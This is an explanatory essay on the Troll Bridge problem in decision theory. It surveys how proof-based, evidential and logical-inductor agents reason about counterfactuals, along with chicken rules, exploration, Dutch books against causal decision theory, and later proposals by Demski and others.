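If Q has a proof of 10 lines and its negation needs 990, Q scores 0.99. In Eisenstat's example, the premises are that PA is consistent and that the agent takes act 1. These contradict each other, so every statement can be proved from them, but some proofs are much longer than others. Proving that the agent gets 10 only requires reading the universe's program. Proving that it gets 0 seems to require Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which takes far longer. The statement that the agent gets 10 therefore scores higher, as it should. But Eisenstat then found a counterexample to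 this version as well. *Counterfactual Induction* describes a later attempt, which builds counterfactuals of this kind into a variant of logical induction.

### An agent that can weigh the risk

In the second version of the problem, an EDT agent still refuses to cross, even though an agent that uses probabilities should be able to do better than one that acts only on proofs. The agent can't be certain that its logic is consistent, but it might think the odds are good. With payoffs of 10 and −10, crossing is worthwhile whenever the chance of an explosion is below one half.

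This agent gives probability 1 to whatever PA proves and probability 0 to whatever PA refutes. It can't condition on an act with probability 0, so it has a chicken rule for that case:

- If the probability of crossing is 0, cross. If the probability of staying is 0, stay.
- Otherwise, take the act with the higher expected utility, and stay if they are equal.

The troll now blows up the bridge if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule. Demski counts this as a dumb reason, since the agent crosses only because it was sure it wouldn't. Let L again be "if the agent crosses, then U = −10":

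1. Suppose that PA proves L.
2. Suppose also that the agent crosses. It does so either because crossing has the higher expected utility or because of the chicken rule.
3. The agent gives L probability 1, so if it can condition on crossing at all, it expects −10 from crossing and 0 from staying. It can't be crossing for the expected utility.
4. It must therefore be crossing because of the chicken rule, so the troll blows up the bridge and U is −10.
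5. So if L is provable, L is true. By Löb's theorem, PA proves L.

The agent gives L probability 1, expects −10 from crossing, and stays.

The size of the loss hardly matters. If the agent lost only 0.000001 in an explosion, step 3 would still hold, because it would still expect less from crossing than from staying. An agent that weighed the risk would cross unless it thought an explosion at least 99.99999% likely. Demski therefore thinks the EDT agent makes an outright mistake, while the proof-based agent only has a strange reason for a defensible choice.

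One reader replied that an agent with logical uncertainty wouldn't need a proof to cross, because a rule of thumb that gave crossing a 99% chance of yielding 10 would be enough. Demski answered that when such an agent finds the proof of L, it still raises its probability for L to 1, so its earlier estimate no longer matters.

Another objection is that step 3 assumes the agent believes L if PA proves L, but an agent with limited computing power may not have found the proof yet. If "PA proves L" means only that a proof exists, the agent may not know of it and may be crossing for good reasons. If it means that the agent can find a proof, step 3 holds, but the ordinary version of Löb's theorem no longer applies because it doesn't cover searches of limited length. Demski uses the second meaning and relies on Andrew Critch's version of the theorem for proofs of limited length. This requires further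 assumptions, since a limited search may not find the proof it needs.

### Trying the bridge

If the agent tried the bridge a few times, it seems it would discover that crossing is safe. But the agent would then be crossing at random and not because crossing is a good idea, so the troll should count this as a dumb reason too. Demski defends this by showing that exploration differs from the chicken rule only by small steps:

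- If you prove that you won't take an act, take it.
- If the probability that you will take an act is 0, take it.
- If the probability that you will take an act is below some small number ε, take it.
- Take each act at random with probability ε.

The two rules at the top are nearly the same for an agent whose probabilities follow its proofs. Raising the threshold from 0 to ε lets the agent gain some experience of every act. Exploration does this too, but its randomness comes from an outside source instead of the agent's own probabilities.

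In the exploring version, the agent faces the bridge repeatedly. On a few rounds it explores by tossing a coin, and on the rest it follows the chicken rule and expected utility as before. The troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses while exploring or if PA is inconsistent. Suppose the agent crosses on a round where PA proves that crossing yields −10. It can prove that staying is better, so it isn't crossing to maximize expected utility. It must be either exploring or following the chicken rule, which Demski takes to happen only if PA is inconsistent. The bridge explodes in both cases. As before, a proof that crossing is bad would make crossing bad, so by Löb's theorem PA proves that crossing is bad.

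Demski works through this argument only for an agent that already knows every consequence of its beliefs, but says that it also applies to agents that find proofs gradually. Demski also claims that an agent using a logical inductor might cross successfully for a long time, collecting 10 on each round and apparently learning that the bridge is safe, until it finds the proof and stops crossing. Demski leaves out the proof of this claim.

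In *passing troll bridge*, Diffractor doubted an earlier sketch of such a proof and examined how particular logical inductors would behave. In this version, crossing yields 1, staying 0.5 and an explosion 0, and the troll responds only to exploration. Diffractor concludes that an agent probably stops crossing if its inductor raises the price of a statement to $1 as soon as the statement has a proof.

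The standard logical inductor appears to be vulnerable too, because of how it limits its traders' budgets. The limit scales down any trade that might lose more than the trader can afford. Buying shares in a statement that has already been proved can't lose money, so the limit doesn't apply. A trader with very little money could therefore wait for a proof of L and then buy enough shares in L to outweigh even a rich trader that had been betting on the bridge. The agent would then believe L and cross only when exploring, and the troll would blow up the bridge each time. L is then true if it is provable, as before, so Löb's theorem can apply. Diffractor shows only that the standard inductor can fail this way, not that it must, and seems to have found a modified inductor that crosses. The evidence against logical inductors is therefore weaker than the evidence against agents that know all the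 consequences of their beliefs.

### Why an ordinary learner is a different case

A reinforcement learning program can also fail to cross. If the troll blows up the bridge whenever the program crosses to explore, a program that starts with a low estimate of the value of crossing never learns to cross. Demski doesn't count this as a true case of Troll Bridge because the result depends on the program's prior. A program that starts with a high enough estimate crosses, gets 10, and keeps crossing. The logical agent, by contrast, refuses to cross regardless of the probability it first gave to its logic being inconsistent.

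In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), Demski turns this into two tests for a true Troll Bridge. The agent must refuse to cross whatever its initial beliefs are, and it must seem that the agent could have crossed safely. An agent that refused because it thought PA was probably inconsistent would fail the first test, and its caution would not be absurd.

A harsher troll can make the reinforcement learning example pass the first test. Suppose the troll also blows up the bridge when a program crosses without a record of successful crossings to justify it. A program that expects crossing to go badly gets blown up when it explores, and one that expects it to go well gets blown up because it has no such record. No program can start the record without first crossing successfully. All such programs fail, but the example no longer passes the second test, because none of them could have crossed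 safely and avoiding a bridge that always explodes is good reasoning.

### Demski's "real smoking lesion"

The smoking lesion was supposed to show an EDT agent giving up something good because of a correlation that its act has no power to change. Troll Bridge has the same structure:

| | Smoking lesion | Troll Bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden fault | A lesion in the arteries | An inconsistent logic |
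| What the fault makes the agent do | Smoke | Cross the bridge |
| Harm that the fault leads to | Lung cancer | An explosion |
| Why the agent refuses | Smoking would be evidence of the lesion | Crossing would imply the inconsistency |

Demski was never satisfied with how the original smoking lesion problem is set up, and has come to think of Troll Bridge as "the real smoking lesion". Yudkowsky and Soares complain that the correlation in the original would disappear if everyone followed EDT. Troll Bridge avoids this complaint because the agent derives the connection between crossing and inconsistency from its own program rather than from statistics about other agents.

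The parallel also suggests that proof-based agents are a kind of EDT agent. An EDT agent conditions on an act, while a proof-based agent assumes the act and looks at what it can then prove, so both treat a possible act as new information. Demski has defended EDT against many objections of this type but says those defences don't work for Troll Bridge. The tickle defence, for instance, needs something like a craving that the agent can notice before it decides, and an agent that reasons in PA has no such sign of whether PA is consistent.

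Eisenstat originally presented Troll Bridge as an argument for CDT, in a broad sense that covers any theory whose counterfactuals can differ from conditional probabilities. An agent using such a theory could prove L and still expect to get 10 if it crossed, which would block the proof.

### Is the agent's reasoning sane after all?

One reader's restatement makes the proof-based agent's argument sound sensible. If the agent crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea, which requires proving that its own logic is consistent. Only an inconsistent logic can prove its own consistency, so the bridge would explode and the agent had better stay.

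Demski agreed that this is a fair summary and that the reasoning isn't obviously absurd, but argued that we shouldn't judge an act by first assuming that we would have to be insane to do it. Suppose a chess player sees that she can force checkmate in four moves by putting her queen in danger. She reasons that only poor players put their queens in danger, and that a poor player would bungle the next few moves and miss the checkmate, so she rejects the winning move. Demski thinks she should work out where the move leads before deciding whether it is a poor one.

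The reader replied that evidence about one's own ability is often relevant. A player whose skill varies from day to day, and who has already made several bad moves today, should be careful about attacks that depend on precise play later. Demski conceded this. It can even make sense to expect more mistakes after a move that looks foolish. The reasoning goes wrong when it is circular, so that the move looks foolish only because the player expects to make mistakes after it, and she expects them only because it looks foolish.

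Whether the proof-based agent is reasoning in a circle is debatable. It has an independent reason to avoid the bridge, because it can't prove that crossing is safe and is built not to take unproved risks, so if it did cross, something really would have gone wrong. Demski therefore allows that its reasoning may be closer to the sensible chess player's. The EDT agent has no such reason, since it is supposed to take calculated risks. The only evidence that crossing is foolish is the proof of L, which works only because the agent would act on it.

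Another reader thought the agent was deciding whether to cross with a conditional suited only to predicting what would happen. In this reader's view, somebody who knew the agent's program and saw it stepping onto the bridge should infer that its logic was inconsistent and expect an explosion, but the agent, while deciding, should consider only what its crossing would cause. Demski agreed and said the example was meant to expose this problem.

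A third reader was willing to say that the agent does control whether PA is consistent. If PA proves that something won't happen and it happens anyway, PA is inconsistent, and this applies to the agent's actions too. Demski didn't find this absurd as a general claim, but it still seemed absurd for the agent to be sure that the bridge would collapse just because the agent thinks so, and agents that reason this way do badly.

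### Is the test fair?

The first version is fair by Yudkowsky and Soares's standard, which allows payoffs to depend on what agents do but not on how they decide. Every agent that crosses gets the same payoff, because whether PA is consistent doesn't depend on the agent. If PA is consistent, even a program that crosses without reasoning about it gets 10. The versions with a chicken rule or exploration are harder to defend, because the troll responds to the agent's reason for crossing, so two agents could take the same action and get different payoffs.

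*Musings on Exploration* argues that these versions are unfair because someone could design a similar troll for almost any agent that learns by experiment. Some learning programs explore by overestimating the value of acts they haven't tried, and others add a bonus for what they expect to learn from an act. A troll could blow up the bridge whenever the overestimate or the bonus made the program cross. Even a person might never learn to cross if the troll blew up the bridge whenever she crossed while thinking that she felt like doing something unusual. Random trials are one of the best ways to discover what causes what, and we shouldn't expect an agent to do well in a world designed to punish random trials.

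This is a good objection to drawing conclusions from an agent that learns to avoid the bridge because its trials keep ending in explosions. It is weaker against the logical agents, which can conclude that crossing is bad without seeing an explosion. An agent with a logical inductor might even stop crossing after a long run of successes.

It also matters who decides what counts as a dumb reason. One reader suggested that a reason is bad if the agent crosses although it can prove that crossing is bad, and tried to show that every reasonable agent would then fail. Demski replied that this assumes in advance that agents should judge acts by what they can prove about them, so the troll would punish anyone who judged them differently. He thinks the troll should use a standard that supporters of the theory being tested would accept. Supporters of proof-based agents would normally agree that an inconsistent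 logic is a bad basis for action. But some of them also say that the agent is right to think it controls whether PA is consistent, and therefore consider the problem unfair. Demski regards this as the main point in dispute for the proof-based version.

### The trouble with the chicken rule

All the logical agents that fail here rely on the chicken rule or something like it. Without such a rule, an agent may find a spurious proof and take the $5 in the five-and-ten problem. With the rule, an agent that has proved crossing is bad crosses only if its logic has failed or it is exploring, and the troll blows up the bridge in those cases. The agent can therefore prove that if crossing is provably bad, then crossing is bad. By Löb's theorem, it can then prove that crossing is bad, so it refuses to cross.

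Benson-Tilsen's theorem about search orders seemed to show that agents need the rule. It doesn't conflict with Troll Bridge, because it assumes that PA can prove what the agent's act will yield. In Troll Bridge, crossing actually yields 10, but PA can't prove it. The theorem therefore shows that the rule is necessary in simple problems such as the five-and-ten problem, but it doesn't show whether the rule is enough in problems that depend on the agent's own logic.

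Demski considers giving up the chicken rule but calls this a severe conclusion, since spurious proofs are a much more common danger than trolls. Without the rule, we would need another way to exclude spurious proofs, perhaps a full theory of logical counterfactuals. Comparing proof lengths instead doesn't help, because Eisenstat designed the original example to defeat that approach. Demski also considers the possibility that Troll Bridge is too hard, and that any agent that reasons logically will have some weakness of this kind.

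An agent able to edit its own program might decide for itself whether to keep its exploration rule or chicken rule. "Musings on Exploration" predicts that a capable agent will remove its exploration rule, because an agent that keeps trying everything will eventually do something irreversible, such as launching a nuclear arsenal. A commenter was less sure, because an agent that deleted its chicken rule could lose the ability to reason about acts it isn't going to take, which would be a good reason to keep the rule. The commenter thought it somewhat plausible that an agent could start with the rule, use it to reason about when the rule is useful, and switch it off at the bridge. Exploration may also be less like the chicken rule than it now appears. Eisenstat has pointed out that Löb's theorem no longer holds if we replace "PA proves P" with "P has a probability of at least 95%".

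## Could one theory cross the bridge and also take one box?

Troll Bridge is easy for an agent whose counterfactuals don't have to agree with what it can prove. But such an agent can also keep believing that two-boxing pays better, however often it plays Newcomb's problem. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski looks for a theory that leaves counterfactuals free enough for an agent to cross the bridge but constrains them enough that it learns to take one box.

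### Too strict and too loose

On the inferential theory of counterfactuals, an agent infers the consequences of an act the same way it infers what follows from new information. EDT agents and proof-based agents both do this, and Demski considers it the core intuition behind EDT. This reasoning goes wrong at the bridge because once an agent has proved "if I cross, the bridge explodes", adding "I cross" to what it knows lets it infer "the bridge explodes".

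An agent might manage to cross the bridge if it doesn't become certain of everything it proves. Demski finds this unprincipled. Such an agent loses small amounts of money to anyone who trusts proofs more than it does, so it has a reason to trust them more. If it does, it no longer crosses the bridge, and nothing explains why it should keep doubting its proofs in this one case.

Eisenstat for some time favoured something close to the opposite of the inferential theory. Probability theory requires the probabilities of rain and no rain to add up to 1, but it doesn't dictate how likely rain is. Counterfactual beliefs might work the same way, with a few rules of coherence and no single correct set of beliefs. Demski calls his version of this idea permissive CDT. Write C(A | B) for "if B were so, A would be so". The theory's one basic axiom is:

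C(A | B) and B together imply A.

Under the axiom, if an agent believes it would get $10 by taking one box, and it takes one box, it must get $10 or give up the belief. The agent can therefore test a belief about any act by performing it. The axiom doesn't restrict the agent's beliefs about acts it doesn't take. Demski allows further axioms as long as two-boxing remains a rational choice.

A permissive agent has no chicken rule and no forced exploration. It always takes the act with the highest counterfactual expectation, and it experiments only when it expects to gain more from the information than it loses by experimenting. At Troll Bridge, it can keep its counterfactual expectation of 10 for crossing despite a proof that crossing is bad, so it can still cross.

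### Ten dollars or one

Demski tests the permissive theory on a repeated Newcomb's problem. The small box holds $1, and the big box holds $10 if a perfect predictor forecast that the agent would take only that box. The agent's expectations are prices in a logical inductor's market, where traders buy and sell shares in what each act would pay. Let P be the market's probability that the agent will take one box today. Some traders believe in physical causes and others in logical ones:

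| | Taking one box would pay | Taking both would pay |
|---|---|---|
| Physical-cause hypothesis | 10P | 10P + 1 |
| Logical-cause hypothesis | 10 | 1 |

Suppose the physical-cause traders start with most of the money. On an ordinary day, the agent predictably takes both boxes, so P is close to 0. Both hypotheses then imply that taking both pays about $1. They differ only about what taking one box would pay, and the agent doesn't take one box, so the day's result favours neither.

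On the interesting days, the agent thinks that trying one box might teach it something worth about as much as the dollar it would give up. The two acts then look equally good, and the market can't tell which it will choose. With P at one half, one box is worth $5 and both are worth $6 under the physical-cause hypothesis. The logical-cause hypothesis gives the exact payoff of whichever act the agent takes, while the physical-cause hypothesis is off by $5, so it seems that the logical-cause traders should get rich.

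They don't, because they also have to bet on the act the agent doesn't take. Suppose one of them buys a share in the one-box payoff for $5 and sells a share in the two-box payoff for $6. If the agent takes one box and gets $10, the trader gains $5 on the one-box share. But the payoff also shows that the big box was full. Under the physical-cause hypothesis, the agent would have got $11 by taking both, so the price of the two-box share rises from $6 to $11 and the trader loses $5. If the agent takes both boxes instead, the two-box share falls to $1, which earns the trader $5, and the one-box share falls to $0, which costs $5.

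| The agent takes | Result of the one-box bet | Result of the two-box bet | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box | +$5 | −$5 | $0 |
| Both boxes | −$5 | +$5 | $0 |

The bets cancel for every value of P, because the physical-cause traders always keep the two prices $1 apart. The agent can't also take the other act, so it never observes anything that would correct the price of the bet that lost. It can therefore keep two-boxing indefinitely, apart from a few experiments.

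Demski thinks money bet on the untaken act is probably lost for good, but he hasn't proved that no cleverer trader could profit. One commenter suggested that if the two sides never agree on the price of an untaken act, a range of prices might balance the market. The price might then stay where it was, and the logical-cause traders would keep their gains. Demski said it would be great if this were right.

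Eisenstat once defended the agent's behaviour by arguing that, because the agent takes one box only as an experiment, it might reasonably suspect that the predictor pays $10 for experimenting and wouldn't pay an agent that took one box for its own sake. No experiment could refute this suspicion. Demski replies that it doesn't justify a way of learning that always favours the physical-cause hypothesis, since we want agents to be able to learn what their actions earn by trying them.

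### Betting against an agent's counterfactuals

Demski's main objection to the permissive theory is a Dutch book against agents whose counterfactual expectations differ from the conditional expectations that EDT uses. With the boxes from the last example and P again at one half, the agent's conditional expectation for taking one box is $10, but its counterfactual expectation is only $5.

1. Before the agent chooses, a bookmaker offers it a contract. If the agent takes one box, the contract pays whatever is in the box minus $5. If it takes both, the contract pays nothing.
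2. The agent hasn't started choosing, so it values the contract by its ordinary probabilities, at 0.5 × (10 − 5) = $2.50. It gladly pays 20 cents.
3. While the agent is choosing, the bookmaker offers to buy the contract back for 10 cents. The agent now uses its counterfactuals. If it took one box, it would expect $5, so the contract would pay 5 − 5 = 0. If it took both, the contract would be void. It sells.
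4. The agent has lost 10 cents, whichever boxes it takes.

If the counterfactual expectation is higher, the bookmaker reverses the contract. The bookmaker doesn't need to know anything the agent doesn't, because the contract depends only on the agent's expectations.

Demski concedes that the argument has a gap. An agent that is certain it won't take one box sees no value in the contract and won't buy it. So a two-boxer who knows she will two-box is safe, because her two expectations have to agree only about the act she will take. Demski thinks real agents are seldom so certain of their choices.

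One reader objected that the agent may be uncertain only because it explores at random. In that case, most of the time it doesn't explore, the contract is about to become worthless, and selling it is sensible. When exploring does make the agent take one box, it may keep the contract and profit. Demski answers that CDT would still advise such an agent to sell, and that a decision theory should give good advice even to agents that don't follow it perfectly. Another reader worried that owning the contract might change which boxes the agent takes. Demski would make the stakes so small that they could only break a tie.

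Vanessa Kosoy asked why an agent should care about losing to traders who can't offer it these bets in its actual environment. Demski accepts that this is a weakness but points out that Dutch-book reasoning has repeatedly led to principles that are attractive for other reasons.

### Selling boxes to a causal decision theorist

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, describe a seller with an obvious motive to exploit CDT agents. She offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may buy one or neither. Yesterday she put $3 in each box that she predicted he wouldn't buy. Her predictions are 75% accurate, so the box he buys contains money a quarter of the time, and he loses $1 − 0.25 × $3 = $0.25 on average.

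A CDT buyer nevertheless buys one. Let p₀, p₁ and p₂ be his probabilities that she predicted he would buy nothing, box 1 or box 2. Box 1 is then full with probability p₀ + p₂, and box 2 with probability p₀ + p₁. These two probabilities add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one of them is 50% or more. Since he can't affect the contents now, he expects to gain at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50 by buying that box.

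Oesterheld and Conitzer add an earlier choice to turn the average loss into a certain one. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, she offers to cancel the sale for 20 cents. The buyer foresees that on Tuesday he will buy a box and lose 25 cents on average, so he pays, although he could have kept all his money by refusing both offers. In Newcomb's problem, a causal decision theorist can explain why she would commit to one-boxing in advance but take two boxes later, because she loses her influence over the prediction in between. The buyer can't give this explanation, because the prediction was already made on Sunday. He evaluates a choice he is making now differently from one he will make tomorrow, and Demski's bookmaker makes money from the same difference.

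The buyer could try to be unpredictable, but the seller needs to predict only slightly better than chance. If she predicts which box he will take with 55% accuracy, she can put $2.10 in the other box. He then values at least one box at $1.05 or more, while the box he buys is worth 0.45 × 2.10 = 94.5 cents on average. Tossing a coin would help, but the seller can leave both boxes empty if she sees him do it. If the buyer is a deterministic program and she has read its code, she can predict its choice exactly.

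In *More troublesome sequential choices*, Schwarz denies that CDT recommends buying a box. In the version of CDT he prefers, an act must have the highest expected utility at the moment of choice, when the buyer's beliefs already reflect what he is about to do. A buyer about to take either box thinks it is probably empty and would rather have the other. If he is about to take neither, he thinks both are full. So he stays undecided. If the seller can't foresee how this indecision will end, the buyer makes a profit on average and has no reason to pay on Monday.

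That leaves a seller who can foresee it. No choice is then stable, and Schwarz thinks that declining both boxes is intuitively better than buying one, though he would understand someone who held that rationality gives no guidance here. Paying 20 cents would then be a precaution against one's own expected foolishness. This defence is plausible for people but less convincing for a program that someone else can run in advance, since this is the case in which his theory gives no answer.

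Other repairs to CDT also have drawbacks. A buyer who follows the policy he would have committed to on Monday avoids the certain loss, but he still buys a box when there is no Monday offer. A buyer who considers several probability distributions, and judges each act by the one that is worst for it, buys nothing, but he would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

*A Dutch book for CDT thirders* (2020) argues against CDT using the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which a coin toss determines whether someone wakes once or twice, with no memory of any earlier waking. Philosophers disagree about whether, on waking, she should assign heads a probability of one half or one third. The paper gives a Dutch book against CDT agents who answer one third, and Hitchcock had published one in 2004 against those who answer one half, so CDT agents are vulnerable whichever answer they give. According to the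 paper, the flaw in CDT is that it lets the value of outcomes the agent knows to be impossible influence its choice.

The two expectations could also come to agree through a change in EDT's. *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (Huttegger 2023) develops the tickle defence into an account of deliberation. An agent that finds itself leaning towards an act treats this as evidence about the world, recalculates, and adjusts its leaning. As it repeats this, the act itself provides less and less further evidence. Huttegger argues that EDT and CDT then agree more widely than philosophers had thought, and conflict only when an agent expects not to be fully effective in acting. But in Newcomb's problem the tickle defence leads EDT to take both boxes, so this kind of agreement won't produce a one-boxing agent.

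### Agreeing in fact but not in every supposition

Demski accepts that counterfactual and conditional expectations should be equal, but not that an agent should calculate one from the other. The two can be equal in every situation that actually arises and still differ in a situation that the agent only supposes, and this difference is enough to let the agent cross the bridge.

Suppose an agent chooses by its counterfactuals and expects 10 from crossing and 0 from staying, on both measures. Let L again be the statement that if the agent crosses, it gets −10.

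1. Suppose that PA proves L. The agent's conditional expectation for crossing falls to −10.
2. Its counterfactual expectation can stay at 10, so it can still cross.
3. It would then be crossing because crossing looked best, which isn't a dumb reason. The troll leaves the bridge alone, and the agent gets 10.
4. So a proof of L would no longer make L true, and Löb's theorem doesn't supply a proof of L.
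5. Without that proof, nothing lowers the conditional expectation. It stays at 10, equal to the counterfactual one.

The two expectations differ only inside the supposition in step 1, so a bookmaker can never exploit the difference. One might try to restore the problem with a troll that blows up the bridge whenever an agent crosses while its two expectations disagree. Demski replies that this troll would punish any agent that didn't decide as EDT does, and EDT agents don't cross. No agent could then cross safely, so staying off the bridge would be sensible.

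In this example, the two expectations agree because Demski chose the numbers. He wants a theory he calls restrictive, whose rules should make an agent's counterfactuals approach its conditional expectations as it learns, without forcing them to be equal at every moment or to follow every proof. He argues that a patient agent would bring them together by itself. While the two disagreed about an act, trying it would be informative, so the agent would keep trying it unless it feared a disaster. But the repeated Newcomb's problem shows that trying acts isn't enough if the market draws the wrong lesson from the results.

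### Refunding the losing bets

One way to change that lesson is to refund bets about acts the agent doesn't take. Suppose the logical-cause trader makes the same two bets as before. If the agent takes one box, the trader gains $5 on the one-box share and gets a refund on the other. If the agent takes both, the trader gains $5 on the two-box share. Logical-cause traders now grow richer either way, so the agent learns that one-boxing pays $10.

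However, ordinary refunded bets don't get the agent across the bridge, because they amount to the inferential theory. A trader can build a bet on "safe, given that the agent crosses" from a share in "the agent crosses and is safe" and another share that refunds the bet if the agent doesn't cross. Once PA has proved that crossing leads to an explosion, the first share is worthless, so the probability of being safe given crossing falls to 0.

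Demski therefore proposes a contract that traders can't take apart. It pays if the agent crosses and is safe, and the market refunds it if the agent stays. A trader who has seen the proof of L can bet on an explosion, but makes money only if the agent crosses and the bridge explodes. If every crossing ends safely, nobody profits from the proof, and the contract's price can stay high.

To keep the contract, Demski would have to reject the usual formula for P(A | B) even when P(B) isn't zero. Philosophers have already questioned the formula for cases where P(B) is zero, since it then divides by zero. He admits that the contract "sounds like a huge hack". He thought someone had once worked out something similar for logical inductors, but he, Garrabrant and Eisenstat couldn't quickly reconstruct it.

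Refunds also bring back the problem of the rich trader who kept the agent from taking the $10 bill. Demski expects that the agent would still need the chicken rule to make it try the acts it avoids. The rule contributed to earlier agents' failure at Troll Bridge, but he thinks it may be harmless here, because an agent that crosses might have done so because the contract's price favoured crossing. Its crossing therefore doesn't prove that its reason was dumb.

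### Where would the beliefs come from?

One commenter objected that it isn't enough for an agent to happen to believe that crossing would yield a utility of 10. The agent needs some method for working out its counterfactuals, and the troll could target that method. Suppose the method is a system of reasoning X, separate from PA, and the troll blows up the bridge if X is inconsistent. If X is enough like ordinary logic, the original argument can be repeated inside X, and the agent again doesn't cross. Even a system that never explicitly uses proofs might come to work in much the same way.

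Demski answers that X can be extremely weak, because the permissive approach lets counterfactuals violate logic. In particular, a proof of "if B, then A" shouldn't always make the agent certain that A would happen if it did B. But he agrees that the danger is serious. A universal inductor has no built-in logic, so it has no obvious trouble with the bridge, but it would become vulnerable if it came to believe strongly in something like PA. His own proposal might also fail if the wrong traders started with most of the money. He claims to have made crossing permissible for a rational agent, but not to have shown that refusing is irrational.

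The commenter argued that if we can't say which inference in the Troll Bridge argument is mistaken, then an agent that learns to make good inferences should learn to make that one too. Demski suspects the mistake is treating the logical "if … then" as though it described what would happen. The same mistake misled the agent in the five-and-ten problem, but identifying it there didn't give anyone a general replacement for the logical conditional.

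Kosoy prefers to start from guarantees about how well an agent will do. An infra-Bayesian agent, which plans for the worst case over a set of hypotheses, aims eventually to do at least as well as any true partial hypothesis implies it can. Kosoy noted that these hypotheses can also serve as joint beliefs about acts and observations, much as in EDT. The agent needn't assign probability 1 to what it proves, so it isn't obvious how to pose Troll Bridge for it. Demski finds it quite plausible that such an agent would cross, because it would eventually discard hypotheses that kept it off a safe bridge. His reservation is that the agent's success wouldn't explain how a logical reasoner ought to think. Kosoy suggested studying Troll Bridge with an infra-Bayesian form of logic, but didn't know what would come of it.

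### Attempts since 2021

When Demski published his proposal, he had thought for about a year that the problem of counterfactuals was mostly settled except for some mathematics, which has turned out to be the hard part. A commenter later described a theory that would cross the bridge, avoid the Dutch book and cooperate with copies of itself. The theory wasn't fully formalized and had no account of learning, and the commenter soon added that whether it takes one box depends on how one writes down Newcomb's problem.

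Garrabrant, Eisenstat, Demski and others have also worked on fixed-point decision theory, which Demski described in 2023. In this theory, an agent has beliefs about how the world would respond if it adopted various probabilities. It may adopt only probabilities that would be accurate if it adopted them, and from these it picks the ones with the highest expected utility. The agent acts through self-fulfilling beliefs, as when a robot's motor runs whenever the robot is confident enough that the motor will run.

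In the $1 and $10 version of Newcomb's problem, an agent whose acts follow its beliefs in this way could consistently be sure that it will take one box and find $10, or sure that it will take both and get $1. It would choose the first if it knew that both options were available, but it may never find out. Suppose a false hypothesis always moves the agent's probabilities towards the worse option. Once the agent has settled on that option, the false hypothesis makes the same predictions as the true one, so experience never counts against it. Learning seems possible for options that are stable, meaning that nearby beliefs move the world towards them, but the best option may not be stable. The theory also doesn't say how a proof such as L should affect the agent's beliefs, so it doesn't help with Troll Bridge.

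Nobody appears to have published a complete restrictive theory, and Demski's work in 2025 and 2026 has mostly been about self-trust and updatelessness instead. Even a complete restrictive theory would refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging, which Demski set aside from the start as a problem for updateless theories.
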